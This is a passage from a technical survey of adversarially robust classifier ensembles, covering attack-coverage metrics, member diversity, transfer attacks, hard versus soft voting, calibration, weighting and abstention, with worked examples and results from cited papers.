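Pools A and B are invented examples with five models each. In pool A, one attacked image fools models 1, 2 and 3, another fools 3 and 4, and a third fools 4 and 5. In pool B, there are five attacked images, and each fools a different model. An attacker can fool every model in both pools, so the usual robustness score is the same for both. But to fool at least four of the five models (80% coverage), the attacker needs two images for pool A and four for pool B, so SAR is 0.4 for A and 0.8 for B.

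For a vote, the most relevant coverage is just above one half. The ensemble sees only one image at a time, so an attacker who wants to defeat a majority has to fool most of the members with a single image. One image does this in pool A, but none does in pool B. In general, a single attacked image is enough if SAR at majority coverage equals $1/M$. If SAR is higher, the attacker needs several images to fool a majority of the members and so cannot defeat the vote.

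Finding the smallest set of attacks exactly is computationally infeasible for large pools, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues estimate it greedily:

1. Attack all the models at once, by maximising their average loss.
2. Remove the models that the attack fooled.
3. Attack the remaining models together, and repeat until the coverage is reached.
4. If a joint attack fools nobody, attack one model by itself. Drop that model from the search if this fails too.

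The number of attacks found this way is an upper limit on the true number, so the estimate can make the pool look better than it is. Under their theorem, for 20 models and 85% coverage, the greedy count can be up to 3.8 times the true one, even if every joint attack is the best possible. Imperfect attacks increase the error further.

The experiment compared three pools of 20 MNIST classifiers each. The low-diversity pool consisted of networks without convolutions that differed only in their random initialisation. The medium-diversity pool kept the same architecture but varied the training samples, image distortions and regularisation. The high-diversity pool also varied the architecture, with 16 convolutional networks and four small networks without convolutions. With perturbations limited to 0.05 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1 (about 13 out of 255), the high-diversity pool had a substantially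 higher SAR than the other two, and its SAR was also higher at larger limits.

This seems to favour varying the architecture, but a model that resists every attack also raises SAR, and convolutional networks may be harder to attack than small networks without convolutions. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues say the models were similarly robust individually. Anyone repeating the test should still report each member's own robustness next to SAR, because a pool of strong but near-identical models could also get a high SAR.

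In their second experiment, training on a shared source made a diverse pool of models easier to attack. They trained a ResNet-18 on MNIST, used it to label 240,000 other images of digits, and trained the 20 high-diversity models further on those labels. Afterwards an attacker needed substantially fewer distinct attacks to fool 85% of the pool. The models' individual robustness barely changed, so testing each model separately would have missed the problem. The same thing happened with eight different language models. After all eight had trained on outputs of DeepSeek-R1, the average number of attacks needed to break all of them fell from 5.4 to 4.1.

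SAR allows new attacks for every image, which a universal attacker can't make. A universal version of SAR could count patterns instead and treat a member as broken once its fooling rate exceeds a fixed threshold.

### Which differences help

Training the same network again from a new random start is the easiest way to add a member, but it barely improves robustness. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues used separately trained models to attack ordinary ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy was 16.1% for a single network, 16.4% for an ensemble of three and 17.0% for an ensemble of nine, and these differences are within the noise. This is close to the control that the texture-and-shape experiment lacked, and it suggests that voting among similar networks adds almost nothing against transfer attacks. The result may not hold for universal perturbations on ImageNet, but it strengthens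 the case for choosing members that differ by design.

Transforming the input is little better. One earlier proposal was to train each member on images altered by a different transformation, such as a flip, a rotation or added noise, and to apply the same transformation to each new image before that member classifies it. Liao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *Where Does the Robustness Come from?*, tested this on MNIST with 72 transformations, 14 of them reversible. They trained one network for each reversible transformation and one on the original images, and computed the full transfer matrix.

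With a PGD attack at the large limit of 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 1, about 60% of the successful attacks on one network also fooled another. Attacks on the network trained on digits shifted to the top left transferred most often, at 77%. When the 14 networks voted, attacks on that one member cut accuracy from 99.7% to 16.7%. Even attacks on the ordinary network, which had no vote, cut it to 33.2%. C&W and DeepFool attacks transferred much less, mostly below 15%, so testing with only those would have made the ensemble look very robust.

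This failure is to be expected because training can cancel out the transformation that was meant to make the members differ. If every filter in a convolutional network is mirrored, the new network treats a mirrored image almost exactly as the old one treated the original. A network trained on flipped digits, with a flip applied to its inputs, is therefore practically an ordinary network with a different random initialization. The same is true of 90-degree rotations and, except at the image edges, of shifts.

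Irreversible transformations, such as noise, blurring and compression, did somewhat better. Accuracy stayed at around 50% under PGD, but it hardly improved as the number of members rose from 14 to 56. Liao and colleagues conclude that the limited robustness comes from the transformations and not from having many members. I trust the 50% less than the reversible results, because these ensembles were tested only against attacks computed on the ordinary network. An attacker who approximated the transformations' gradients might well reduce accuracy further.

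There is stronger evidence for varying the training loss. Under the strongest attack that Devvrit and colleagues ran on CIFAR-10, an ensemble of three TRADES models that differed only in their random start reached 54.9% accuracy, less than a point above a single TRADES model, while an ensemble of three models trained with different losses reached 57.3%. Replacing one of the three TRADES models with a PGD model gave 56.0%, even though PGD alone is about seven points weaker than TRADES. A weaker member can therefore help if it fails on different inputs. Changing only a setting within the same loss raised accuracy by less than half a point.

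The evidence on training data and architecture is less consistent. In the reference experiment, varying one did not clearly separate networks more than varying the other. In the MNIST pools, the clear gain came when the architecture varied too. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that equally accurate models can differ enough to limit how well attacks transfer between them. But its defence switches to another model after an attack instead of voting, and most of its analysis concerns decision trees and linear models.

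### Smoother members share more weaknesses

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues found a problem with making each member as robust as possible and then letting them vote. Jacobian regularisation, for example, makes a network more robust by making it smoother. The Lipschitz constant $L$ measures this smoothness. If the input moves by a distance $\epsilon$, the loss changes by at most $L\epsilon$.

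Suppose two members $F$ and $G$ both have this property, and write $R_F$ and $R_G$ for their average losses. An attack of size $\epsilon$ can shift each loss by at most $L\epsilon$, so the gap between them can grow by at most twice that:

$$|R_F(\text{attacked}) - R_G(\text{attacked})| \;\le\; |R_F(\text{clean}) - R_G(\text{clean})| + 2L\epsilon$$

As $L$ shrinks, two members that do equally well on clean images must also do about equally well on attacked ones. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues take this to suggest that attacks will transfer between them more often. The inequality doesn't prove this, since both members could resist the attack equally well, so the evidence for the claim is experimental. They trained trios of ResNet-18s and limited how much each layer could stretch its input. As they tightened the limit, the individual networks became more robust, but attacks transferred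 between them more often.

Their remedy, LOTOS, adds a penalty during training. Every layer has one direction of input that it stretches the most, which is the natural direction for an attacker to use. If $A$ and $B$ are the matching layers of two members and $v_A$ and $v_B$ are those directions, the penalty is

$$\max(0,\ \|A v_B\| - m) + \max(0,\ \|B v_A\| - m)$$

where $m$ is a length that the builder allows. The penalty pushes each layer to respond weakly to the direction that the other layer amplifies most. Applying it to the first layer alone also lowered the transfer rate, which makes it usable for members with different architectures.

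| Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under transfer attacks (%) | 3 members | 9 members |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary networks | 16.4 | 17.0 |
| Smoothed networks | 26.4 | 27.5 |
| Smoothed networks with LOTOS | 32.2 | 45.1 |

A single smoothed network scored 26.2%, so voting among smoothed networks added almost nothing until LOTOS made them differ. With LOTOS, going from three members to nine added 13 points. The gain from LOTOS was much smaller in the main comparison of three-member ensembles, where it reached 36.3%, against 35.2% for smoothing alone. Combining LOTOS with TRS, an earlier method that trains members to have dissimilar gradients, gave 41.5%, against 30.8% for TRS alone.

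These results are hard to reconcile with those for the Jacobian-regularised ensembles of Co and colleagues, which still gained 9 to 12 points over a single regularised network. The datasets, networks and attacks all differed, and any of these differences could explain the discrepancy. These comparisons also tested the LOTOS ensembles only against attacks generated on models outside the ensemble. An attacker with access to the members could look for a direction that all of them amplify moderately, and the penalty does little to prevent such a direction from existing.

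### Scoring every possible trio

With seven candidate models there are 35 possible trios, and a strong attack on each would be expensive. Devvrit and colleagues reduce the cost by attacking only single models:

1. Take $r$ labelled images and divide them equally among the $n$ candidate models.
2. Attack each model on its own share of the images, and pool the attacked images.
3. Run every candidate model on the whole pool and save the labels.
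4. Give each possible ensemble of $k$ members one point for every attacked image that at least $\lceil k/2\rceil$ members label correctly.
5. Choose the ensemble with the most points.

The procedure used about 4,500 images and attacked each one once. Attacking all 35 trios on the same images would have taken about 157,500 attacks. Everything after step 3 is only counting, so trying more combinations takes almost no extra computation.

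To check the scores, they also ran two strong attacks on all 35 trios. Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to +1, was 0.53 for one attack and 0.50 for the other, averaged over three runs. This means the procedure puts two randomly chosen trios in the right order about three times in four. The best trio was among the top three in every run. The procedure is therefore useful for making a shortlist, but the shortlisted ensembles still need to be tested with proper attacks. The exact order at the top matters little, because the five trios they list among the best were all between 59.2% and 59.8% under the stronger attack.

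The winning trio included both the strongest candidate (57.6% by itself) and the weakest (46.9%), so choosing the three most robust models would not have produced this trio.

Each attack in the scoring targets only one model, so two trios may score equally well even though one of them could collapse under a joint attack. The procedure also uses per-input attacks, but it is easy to adapt to universal ones. The builder computes one universal perturbation per candidate, adds each pattern to the same validation images, and saves the labels. The score should then be the worst-case accuracy over the patterns, not their total. Devvrit and colleagues didn't test this version, so its rank correlation is unknown.

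### Do today's vision models still differ?

The texture-and-shape ensemble used networks from 2018. More recent networks may differ less from one another, at least in the features they use. Burgert and colleagues applied their tests, which suppress one cue at a time, to several newer models. The table shows how much of its original accuracy each model kept.

| Accuracy kept (%) | Local shape suppressed | Texture suppressed |
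|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard training | 28 | 80 |
| ResNet-50, newer training | 62 | 87 |
| ConvNeXt | 61 | 91 |
| EfficientNet | 24 | 89 |
| CLIP vision transformer | 76 | 95 |
| People | 76 | 98 |

ConvNeXt and EfficientNet are later convolutional designs. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and learns which patches to relate to each other, and CLIP is a training method that matches images to their captions. The two ResNet-50s have the same architecture but very different results, while the newer one's results are close to ConvNeXt's. An ordinary vision transformer's results were also close to the newer ResNet-50's, although transformers are commonly thought to rely more on shape. So someone building an ensemble can't assume that a transformer and a convolutional network use different cues just because their designs differ.

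*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) still treats vision transformers as more shape-biased, and tests whether this helps on CIFAR-10 images that an attack on a convolutional network had stripped of texture, leaving some of the edges. The transformer kept a smaller share of its accuracy than a second convolutional network did, by 0.08 to 0.11 at all but the weakest settings, although a more shape-biased model should have kept more. Perhaps two convolutional networks have more in common with each other than with a transformer, whichever cue they prefer.

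The most worrying evidence for an ensemble of modern models comes from Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*. They computed universal perturbations at a limit of 12 out of 255 that work on many CLIP image encoders, including ones the attacker never used. An encoder turns an image into a vector, and the attack looks for one pattern that moves the vectors of all images as far as possible from where they were:

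$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{sim}\big(f_i(x+\delta),\, f_i(x)\big)\right]$$

Here $f_1,\dots,f_k$ are the encoders in use at that step and sim is a similarity score. The attacker has a pool of 16, 32 or 64 encoders but uses only a quarter of them at each step. The algorithm favours encoders it has rarely tried and those that the current pattern fools least. Even the smallest pool mixes ResNets, ConvNeXts and two sizes of vision transformer.

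The resulting patterns transferred across encoders, datasets and tasks, and worked on larger models that use a CLIP encoder to answer questions about images or write captions. Transfer improved as the pool of encoders grew. Diversity helps the attacker too, since a pattern made to fool many different encoders is more likely to fool one outside the pool.

However, every encoder in the attacker's pool was a CLIP model, and Huang and colleagues average their main results over several victims, which could hide one that resists. A network trained another way, for instance by adversarial training on labelled images, might withstand such a pattern. An ensemble of only CLIP encoders looks like a poor choice, even if their architectures differ. Huang and colleagues have released their patterns publicly, so a builder can add them to the validation images and see which candidates fail together.

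## Hard or soft voting: when each one wins

The two main experiments favour different voting rules. Soft voting won in the texture-and-shape ensemble of Co and colleagues, with 20.37% against 17.25% for hard voting under the worst pattern. Hard voting won when Devvrit and colleagues combined adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10, although they compared it with summing logits, not averaging probabilities. Much of the difference depends on how the members fail. With three members, hard voting can tolerate one that is confidently wrong, as long as the other two are right. Soft voting can succeed with only one correct member, but one confidently wrong member can also make it fail.

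### When one member is very confident

The two invented examples below each use a three-member ensemble. The "rival" is the strongest wrong class, and the leftover probability is spread thinly over many other classes.

| | Example 1: true class | Example 1: rival | Example 2: true class | Example 2: rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Member 2 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
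| Member 3 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Votes | **2** | 1 | 1 | **2** |
| Average probability | 0.37 | **0.59** | **0.50** | 0.25 |

In example 1, only hard voting is right, because in soft voting member 3's near-certainty outweighs two members' modest confidence in the correct class. In example 2, only soft voting is right, because members 2 and 3 barely prefer the rival but hard voting gives their votes full weight.

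A member's margin is its probability for the true class minus its probability for the rival. The margins are 0.15, 0.15 and −0.97 in example 1, and 0.85, −0.05 and −0.05 in example 2. As long as no third class is in contention, soft voting is right when the mean margin is positive, and hard voting is right when the median margin is positive. The mean uses more of the information than the median, but a single extreme value can shift it a lot.

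Kittler and Alkoot (2003), in *Sum versus vote fusion in multiple classifier systems*, compared soft voting, which adds the members' probabilities, with hard voting. They assumed two classes and equally good members whose errors are independent and follow the same distribution. Soft voting always wins when the errors are Gaussian, but their simulations showed that hard voting may win when the distribution has heavy tails, so that very large errors are fairly common. A member that an attacker has fooled makes this kind of large error. However, the members' errors are not independent under a universal perturbation, because the same pattern reaches every member at once.

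Soft voting limits the damage from one bad member. A margin can't fall below −1, so two other members outweigh a completely fooled one whenever their margins add up to more than 1. For example, if each gives the true class 0.80 and the rival 0.15, their margins add up to 1.30.

Logit summing has no such limit, because the gap between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities, and that ratio has no upper bound. If the fooled member gives the rival class a million times the probability of the true class, the other two must each give the true class more than a thousand times the probability of the rival to outweigh it.

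Multiplying probabilities, as logit summing in effect does, also makes small errors in them more harmful. If one of three members lowers its probability for the true class from 0.02 to 0.01, the product halves, while the average falls by only about 0.003. In *On Combining Classifiers*, Kittler, Hatef and colleagues (1998) found that the sum rule, which adds probabilities, outperformed the other combination rules they tested, though they didn't test against attackers.

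### The ceiling on hard voting

The members' accuracies under a pattern put an upper limit on what a majority vote can achieve. Let $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ be the shares of images that three members label correctly under the pattern, and let $H$ be the accuracy of hard voting. The sum $a_1+a_2+a_3$ is the average number of correct votes per image. Every correct majority uses up at least two of them, so $2H$ can't exceed the sum. A correct majority also leaves out at most one member, so it must include at least one of any two. Together these give

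$$H \;\le\; \min\Big\{\tfrac{1}{2}(a_1+a_2+a_3),\;\; a_1+a_2,\;\; a_1+a_3,\;\; a_2+a_3\Big\}$$

Under the SIN+IN pattern, half the sum of the members' accuracies is 25.7%, but the accuracies of the two weakest members, IN at 13.1% and SIN+IN at 8.3%, add up to the lower ceiling of 21.4% mentioned earlier. Hard voting couldn't have exceeded that ceiling even if SIN had labelled every image correctly instead of 30.0% of them.

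Hard voting's lowest accuracy over all the patterns Co and colleagues tried is 17.25%, so its accuracy under the SIN+IN pattern must be between 17.25% and 21.4%. The same calculation gives upper limits of 44.2% for the IN pattern and 37.7% for the SIN pattern. This fits the earlier guess that SIN+IN was the worst case, which the paper doesn't name, but the lowest upper limit doesn't prove the lowest accuracy.

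If three members with these accuracies were independent, a majority would be correct on only about 7% of images. The actual figure is at least two and a half times as high, so the members tended to be right on the same images. Presumably some images are easy enough that several networks classify them correctly despite the adversarial pattern. This overlap helped hard voting because a single correct vote can't form a majority.

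Kuncheva, Whitaker and Shipp (2003), in *Limits on the majority vote accuracy in classifier fusion*, worked out the general limits for members of equal accuracy $p$. They called the best arrangement of correct answers the pattern of success and the worst the pattern of failure. In the pattern of success, each correct majority has exactly as many correct votes as it needs and no others are wasted. In the pattern of failure, as many images as possible fall just one vote short. For three members the limits are

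$$\max\Big\{0,\ \frac{3p-1}{2}\Big\} \;\le\; H \;\le\; \min\Big\{1,\ \frac{3p}{2}\Big\}$$

With $p = 0.6$, the vote can be right on anywhere from 40% to 90% of images. *Is Independence Good For Combining Classifiers?*, by Kuncheva, Whitaker and colleagues, lists all 28 ways in which three classifiers can each get six out of ten objects right. Independent classifiers would reach 64.8%. Twelve of the 28 arrangements beat that, eleven matched the 60% of a single classifier, and five did worse. The exercise doesn't show which arrangement a real ensemble will have.

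They also looked for a way to predict the vote from pairs of classifiers, using Yule's Q. For two classifiers, let $N_{11}$ be the number of objects that both get right, $N_{00}$ the number that both get wrong, and $N_{10}$ and $N_{01}$ the numbers that only one gets right. Then

$$Q = \frac{N_{11}N_{00} - N_{01}N_{10}}{N_{11}N_{00} + N_{01}N_{10}}$$

Q is zero for independent classifiers and negative for classifiers that tend to err on different objects. In the best arrangement, which reached 90%, every pair had a Q of −0.5. But Q turned out to be a poor guide to the rest. Two of the 28 arrangements have a Q of 0.33 for every pair, and yet the vote is right on 80% of objects in one and 40% in the other:

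| Number of objects | 80% arrangement | 40% arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| All three right | 2 | 4 |
| Exactly two right | 6 | 0 |
| Exactly one right | 0 | 6 |
| None right | 2 | 0 |

In either arrangement, any two of the classifiers are both right on four objects and both wrong on two, so every pairwise statistic has the same value in the two arrangements.

A well-known guarantee in the other direction is of little use under a strong attack. *How many classifiers do we need?* (2024) quotes the rule that a majority vote's error is at most twice the members' average error. For three members the factor is 1.5, by the same counting argument as before. Under the SIN+IN pattern, the members' average error is about 83%, so the upper bound is 124%, which is higher than any possible error.

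None of these limits applies to soft voting. Suppose that each of three members gives the true class 0.45 and a different wrong class 0.55. Every member is wrong, but the true class has an average of 0.45 and each wrong class only 0.18, so soft voting is right. The members' accuracies therefore can't cap its accuracy. (In the ImageNet experiment, soft voting's 20.37% was in fact below the 21.4% ceiling.)

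### Why soft voting won on ImageNet

If the SIN+IN pattern was the worst for hard voting, SIN was right on 30.0% of the images, but a second member was also right on at most 17.25%, so SIN was the only correct member on at least 12.75%. Hard voting gets all of those wrong. Soft voting can get some right if SIN is confident and the other two have low confidence or favor different wrong classes, which is quite possible with 1,000 classes. Getting about a quarter of these images right would explain soft voting's three-point lead. Co and colleagues don't report the members' probabilities, so this explanation is a guess based on the accuracies.

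The choice of attacks may also have helped soft voting, since Co and colleagues didn't optimise any pattern to drive the ensemble's average towards a particular wrong class.

On unattacked images, soft voting also handled SIN, the least accurate member, better than hard voting did. In older work, *Investigating The Fusion of Classifiers Designed Under Different Bayes Errors*, Alkoot and Kittler similarly found that adding a weaker classifier made voting worse but left the sum rule unaffected. When a weak classifier makes a mistake with low confidence, the mistake has little effect on an average but still counts as a full vote in hard voting.

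A later experiment with attacks computed on other models gave a similar result. *On the Robustness of Distributed Machine Learning against Transfer Attacks* (2024) compared averaging, hard voting and voting weighted by each member's confidence. With three members, hard voting had 3% lower clean accuracy than averaging and 2% lower robustness. With seven members, the differences were 2% and 1%. Confidence-weighted voting was about 1% below averaging on both measures at either size.

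The confidence-weighted vote gets both invented examples right, with the true class winning by 1.10 to 0.98 in example 1 and by 0.90 to 0.70 in example 2. But it did worse than plain averaging in the experiment, so the invented examples help explain the rules but can't be used to rank them.

### Why hard voting won on CIFAR-10

Devvrit and colleagues trained three ensemble members, one each with PGD, TRADES and MART adversarial training. They attacked the ensemble itself with per-input attacks limited to about 8 out of 255. Individually, the members had robust accuracies of 46.9%, 54.1% and 54.9%.

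| Rule or model | Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 (%) |
|---|---|
| Best single member (MART) | 54.9 |
| Logit summing | 51.9 |
| Hard voting | 57.3 |

Logit summing was three points worse than using MART alone. Testing each member on the images produced by the attack on the summed logits shows why. TRADES still labelled 65.5% correctly and MART 66.8%, but PGD only 48.8%. TRADES and MART were about 12 points more accurate than when an attacker targeted them directly, while PGD did hardly any better. The attack had worked mainly through PGD, whose wrong logits pulled the sum towards the wrong class. This is example 1 on a large scale, since two of the three members still had the right answer for most of the images.

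The comparison depends on the weak member. Devvrit and colleagues repeated it with five kinds of adversarial training whose robust accuracies lie within about one point of each other. The best of 20 different trios with logit summing reached 57.9%, and the best of ten trios with hard voting reached 59.2%. Hard voting's lead therefore shrank from 5.4 points to 1.3 when the members were similarly robust, although logit summing's best score came from twice as many trios.

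The order was reversed when all three members were of the same kind. Three TRADES networks that differed only in their random start reached 56.4% with logit summing and 54.9% with hard voting. No member is a much easier target than the others, and they share most of their weak points. Adding their scores can still smooth out some random differences between them, and it keeps the information about how close each decision was, which a vote discards.

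These results don't show that hard voting beats averaging probabilities. There is no fixed limit on how far a fooled PGD member can shift a sum of logits, but in a three-member ensemble it can add at most one third to a class's average probability. Soft voting might well have performed between hard voting and summing logits. However, adversarially trained networks often give modest probabilities even when they are right, and one confident wrong member could then still decide the averaged prediction.

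Hard voting does have a simple guarantee of its own. In work on language models, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) states that a majority vote is robust on an input if most members give the same label for every permitted change to that input. The remaining members can output anything at all. For probability averaging, it uses a separate argument based on the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Applied to an image classifier, with $\bar p$ as the ensemble's average, the inequality is

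$$\mathrm{JS}\big(\bar p(x),\,\bar p(x+\delta)\big) \;\le\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathrm{JS}\big(p_m(x),\,p_m(x+\delta)\big)$$

The average output therefore never shifts more than the members' outputs do on average. But if the top two classes were already close, a small shift can change the label.

### Is hard voting only harder to attack?

Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, argue that hard voting can look more robust than it is because it gives the attacker so little to work with. They tested defences for text classifiers against attacks that replace words with synonyms. Two of the defences, SAFER and RanMASK, make many randomly altered copies of a text, run one classifier on all of them and combine the outputs. SAFER swaps words at random and RanMASK hides them. On a dataset of news articles, the attack TextFooler left these accuracies:

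| Accuracy under attack (%) | Averaged logits | Hard voting |
|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 31.8 | 78.6 |
| RanMASK, 5% of words hidden | 21.5 | 68.6 |
| RanMASK, 90% of words hidden | 37.9 | 47.9 |

The undefended classifier scored 19.1%. Each defence had the same clean accuracy under both rules, so the voting rule alone made a difference of up to 47 points.

TextFooler tries replacements for a word and keeps one that lowers the score of the correct class. If none does, it leaves the word unchanged. With hard voting, the score is the share of copies that vote for each class. When the copies are nearly identical, almost all of them vote the same way, so the share stays close to 100% even as the underlying logits move towards a mistake, and the attacker gets no signal that a replacement helped. Hiding 90% of the words makes the copies much more varied, so the vote shares should respond more gradually.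 Hard voting's advantage there was only ten points, as one would expect if most of the larger gaps came from the attacker lacking that signal.

Li and colleagues still expect voting to help in practice, because real attackers face the same difficulty, but they recommend logit summing for proving that a defence works. Their result is more a warning about weak evaluations than a measure of how well voting among different image classifiers works, because their ensembles contain only one classifier and their attacker sees only the combined output.

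The objection is weaker against Devvrit and colleagues, who gave their attacker access to each member and designed attacks specifically for voting. Even so, their results depended heavily on the choice of attack. Hard voting kept 65.2% under an attack on the summed logits, but only 57.3% under a stronger attack on the individual members. Using the first figure would have put hard voting 13 points ahead of logit summing instead of 5.4. A better attack could shrink that lead further.

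### Temperature and calibration

A builder doesn't have to treat the rules as separate options, because a single setting connects them. Dividing every logit by a temperature $T$ before the softmax changes how confident a member is without changing which class it ranks first. A low temperature pushes the top probability towards 1. In the limit, each member gives all its probability to one class, and soft voting becomes a count of votes. At a very high temperature, the probabilities are nearly equal, and the softmax is approximately linear:

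$$\frac{e^{z_c/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}} \;\approx\; \frac{1}{C} + \frac{z_c-\bar z}{C\,T}$$

where $\bar z$ is the member's average logit. Averaging this over the members ranks the classes by their summed logits. So soft voting turns into plurality voting as $T$ approaches zero and into logit summing as $T$ grows. The table shows the average probabilities for the two invented examples as the temperature falls.

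| Temperature | Example 1: true class | Example 1: rival | Example 2: true class | Example 2: rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | **0.59** | **0.50** | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | **0.52** | 0.48 | **0.57** | 0.43 |
| 0.1 | **0.64** | 0.36 | 0.45 | **0.55** |

At 0.1, soft voting gives the same answers as hard voting in both examples. At 0.25 it gets both right, but there is no reason to expect 0.25 to suit a real ensemble, whose builder would have to choose a value using validation images.

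Lowering the temperature also brings back the gradient masking of hard voting, because the gradients shrink towards zero as the probabilities approach 0 and 1. An evaluator should therefore also compute attacks at a normal temperature and test them on the low-temperature ensemble.

A temperature can also be used to calibrate a member. A member is calibrated if, for example, it is right on about 80% of the images for which its top probability is 0.8. The temperature is usually chosen to minimise cross-entropy on clean images held back from training. Calibration matters in soft voting because an overconfident member has too much influence on the average. It doesn't affect hard voting, because the temperature doesn't change any member's first choice.

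In example 1, calibration could help by softening member 3 alone. The other two members have margins of 0.15 each, so soft voting becomes right once member 3's margin rises from −0.97 to above −0.30. Sharpening all the members also corrects this mistake. Overconfident networks are common, and calibrating them means using a temperature above 1, which moves soft voting away from hard voting when applied to every member.

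Calibration on clean images does not by itself protect the ensemble, though. The chosen temperature is right on average for ordinary photographs, but an attacker can still make a well-calibrated member very confident in a wrong class. A builder should also check the members' confidence under attack, because soft voting will do badly if the fooled members are much more confident than the correct ones.

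### Weights for individual members

Giving better members more weight has little effect in hard voting with three members. As long as no member's weight exceeds the other two combined, any two that agree still win, so the weights matter only when all three disagree. If one member's weight does exceed the other two combined, the ensemble always outputs that member's prediction.

For two classes and independent errors, the best weight for a member with accuracy $a$ is $\log\frac{a}{1-a}$. The clean accuracies of the ImageNet members give weights of 1.16 for IN, 0.41 for SIN and 1.08 for SIN+IN. Although SIN's weight is only about a third of IN's, the largest weight is smaller than the sum of the other two, so these weights would never overturn a majority. Kuncheva and Rodríguez count the plain majority vote's lack of tuning after the members are trained as one of its great assets, and with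 three members, tuning the weights usually gains little.

In soft voting, weights have a gradual effect:

$$\hat y(x) = \arg\max_c \sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m\, p_m(c\mid x), \qquad \sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m = 1$$

Giving an easily fooled member a lower weight reduces the harm it can do, and this would be worth testing on a member such as PGD. Giving a member a weight above one half is dangerous because it can then decide the result alone whenever it is nearly certain. In logit summing, halving a member's weight is the same as doubling its temperature.

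Tuning the weights on a known attack is risky too. SIN has by far the best accuracy under the SIN+IN pattern, so a builder who used only that pattern would give SIN most of the weight. An attacker could then switch to the SIN pattern, under which SIN labels fewer than 8% of images correctly. The builder should choose the weights by their worst result over several patterns, including ones computed on the weighted ensemble.

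### Choosing a rule

If the builder saves the members' logits as well as their labels while choosing members, they can score any of the rules and try other temperatures with arithmetic alone. The ceiling is worth calculating first, because if a pattern leaves only one of three members reliably correct, hard voting can't meet the target and the options are soft voting or different members.

Soft voting is the better starting point when the members are about equally hard to fool, or when one has clearly lower clean accuracy but assigns low confidence to its mistakes. Hard voting makes more sense when one member is much easier to fool than the rest and makes high-confidence errors under attack, provided the others usually agree on the right label. It is also the safer choice when the members' probabilities come from very different training methods and there is no good data for calibrating them.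 Logit summing has some support for members of the same kind, but is a poor choice when one member is fragile.

The saved outputs can only narrow the choice, because the evaluator then has to test each rule against the strongest attack they can design for it. If hard and soft voting score within a point or two of each other, soft voting is preferable, because its score is less likely to be due to gradient masking.

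## Abstaining when the members disagree

Abstaining withholds some wrong labels, which helps if a human reviewer or a backup system can take over, but it also withholds some correct ones, on both ordinary and attacked images.

Suppose a wrong label costs $c_w$, a missing label costs $c_0$ and a right label costs nothing. If the ensemble's best guess has probability $q$ of being right, the expected cost of guessing is $(1-q)\,c_w$, so abstaining is cheaper when

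$$q < 1 - \frac{c_0}{c_w}$$

If a wrong label is 20 times as bad as having to review the input, the ensemble should abstain whenever its guess is less than 95% likely to be right. If a missing label is as bad as a wrong one, abstaining never helps.

### Three treatments of a split vote

Co and colleagues' ensemble gives no output when no class has a majority. Devvrit and colleagues' ensemble instead outputs the label of a random member, so it never abstains. BUZz, the defence that Mahmood, Nguyen and colleagues (2019) present in *Buffer Zone based Defense against Adversarial Examples in Image Classification*, gives a label only when every member agrees on it.

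An invented example shows how much the choice matters. Three members label 1,000 images correctly, and an attack then changes their votes as follows:

| Votes under attack | Images |
|---|---|
| All three right | 200 |
| Two right, one wrong | 250 |
| One right, two wrong with different labels | 210 |
| One right, two wrong with the same label | 100 |
| All wrong, with three different labels | 90 |
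| All wrong, two with the same label | 100 |
| All wrong, all with the same label | 50 |

The same votes lead to very different results under the three treatments:

| Treatment | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | No label (%) | Right among labelled images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random member decides a split | 52 | 48 | 0 | 52 |
| No label without a majority | 45 | 25 | 30 | 64 |
| No label without unanimity | 20 | 5 | 75 | 80 |

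Random choice has the best accuracy and unanimity the worst, but unanimity makes about a tenth as many errors. An ensemble with 45% accuracy could mislabel all of the other 55% of images or abstain on some of them. An evaluator should therefore report the shares of correct labels, wrong labels and abstentions, for clean images and for each attack. The evaluator should also look for two worst cases, because the pattern that causes the most errors may not cause the most abstentions.

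In this example, random choice scores seven points higher than abstaining, purely by luck. When three members give three different labels, at most one of them is right, so a random pick succeeds at most a third of the time. Devvrit and colleagues don't report how often their members split three ways, so it is unknown how much of their 57.3% comes from lucky guesses. Random choice can also give the same image a different label the next time. If an application always needs a label, the soft-voting label is probably a better fallback, because it uses the members' probabilities.

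### What "no majority" means for averaged probabilities

Co and colleagues don't define a majority for soft voting or explain how they scored abstentions, but their results give some strong hints.

Soft voting probably chose the class with the highest average probability and hardly ever abstained. Its clean accuracy was almost the same as that of IN, which always answers. This would be hard to explain if soft voting had required an average probability above one half, the obvious threshold, unless Co and colleagues left abstentions out of the calculation. With 1,000 classes, an ImageNet network quite often gives its top class less than half the probability even when that class is right, and averaging in a weaker member such as SIN would push more right answers below the threshold.

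Hard voting had lower clean accuracy than both IN and SIN+IN, so its abstentions almost certainly counted as errors. Leaving out the abstentions should have raised its accuracy above the best member's, because images on which at least two members agree are easier than average.

If both inferences are right, the experiment compared a rule that abstains with one that almost never does, and some of soft voting's lead came from answering more often. Readers can check both inferences in the code that Co and colleagues released.

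### Whether fooled members agree

How often two fooled members choose the same wrong class depends on how their errors are spread over the classes. Let $q_1(c)$ and $q_2(c)$ be the shares of two members' errors that fall in class $c$. If both members are wrong and choose their wrong classes independently, they agree with probability

$$\sum_c q_1(c)\,q_2(c)$$

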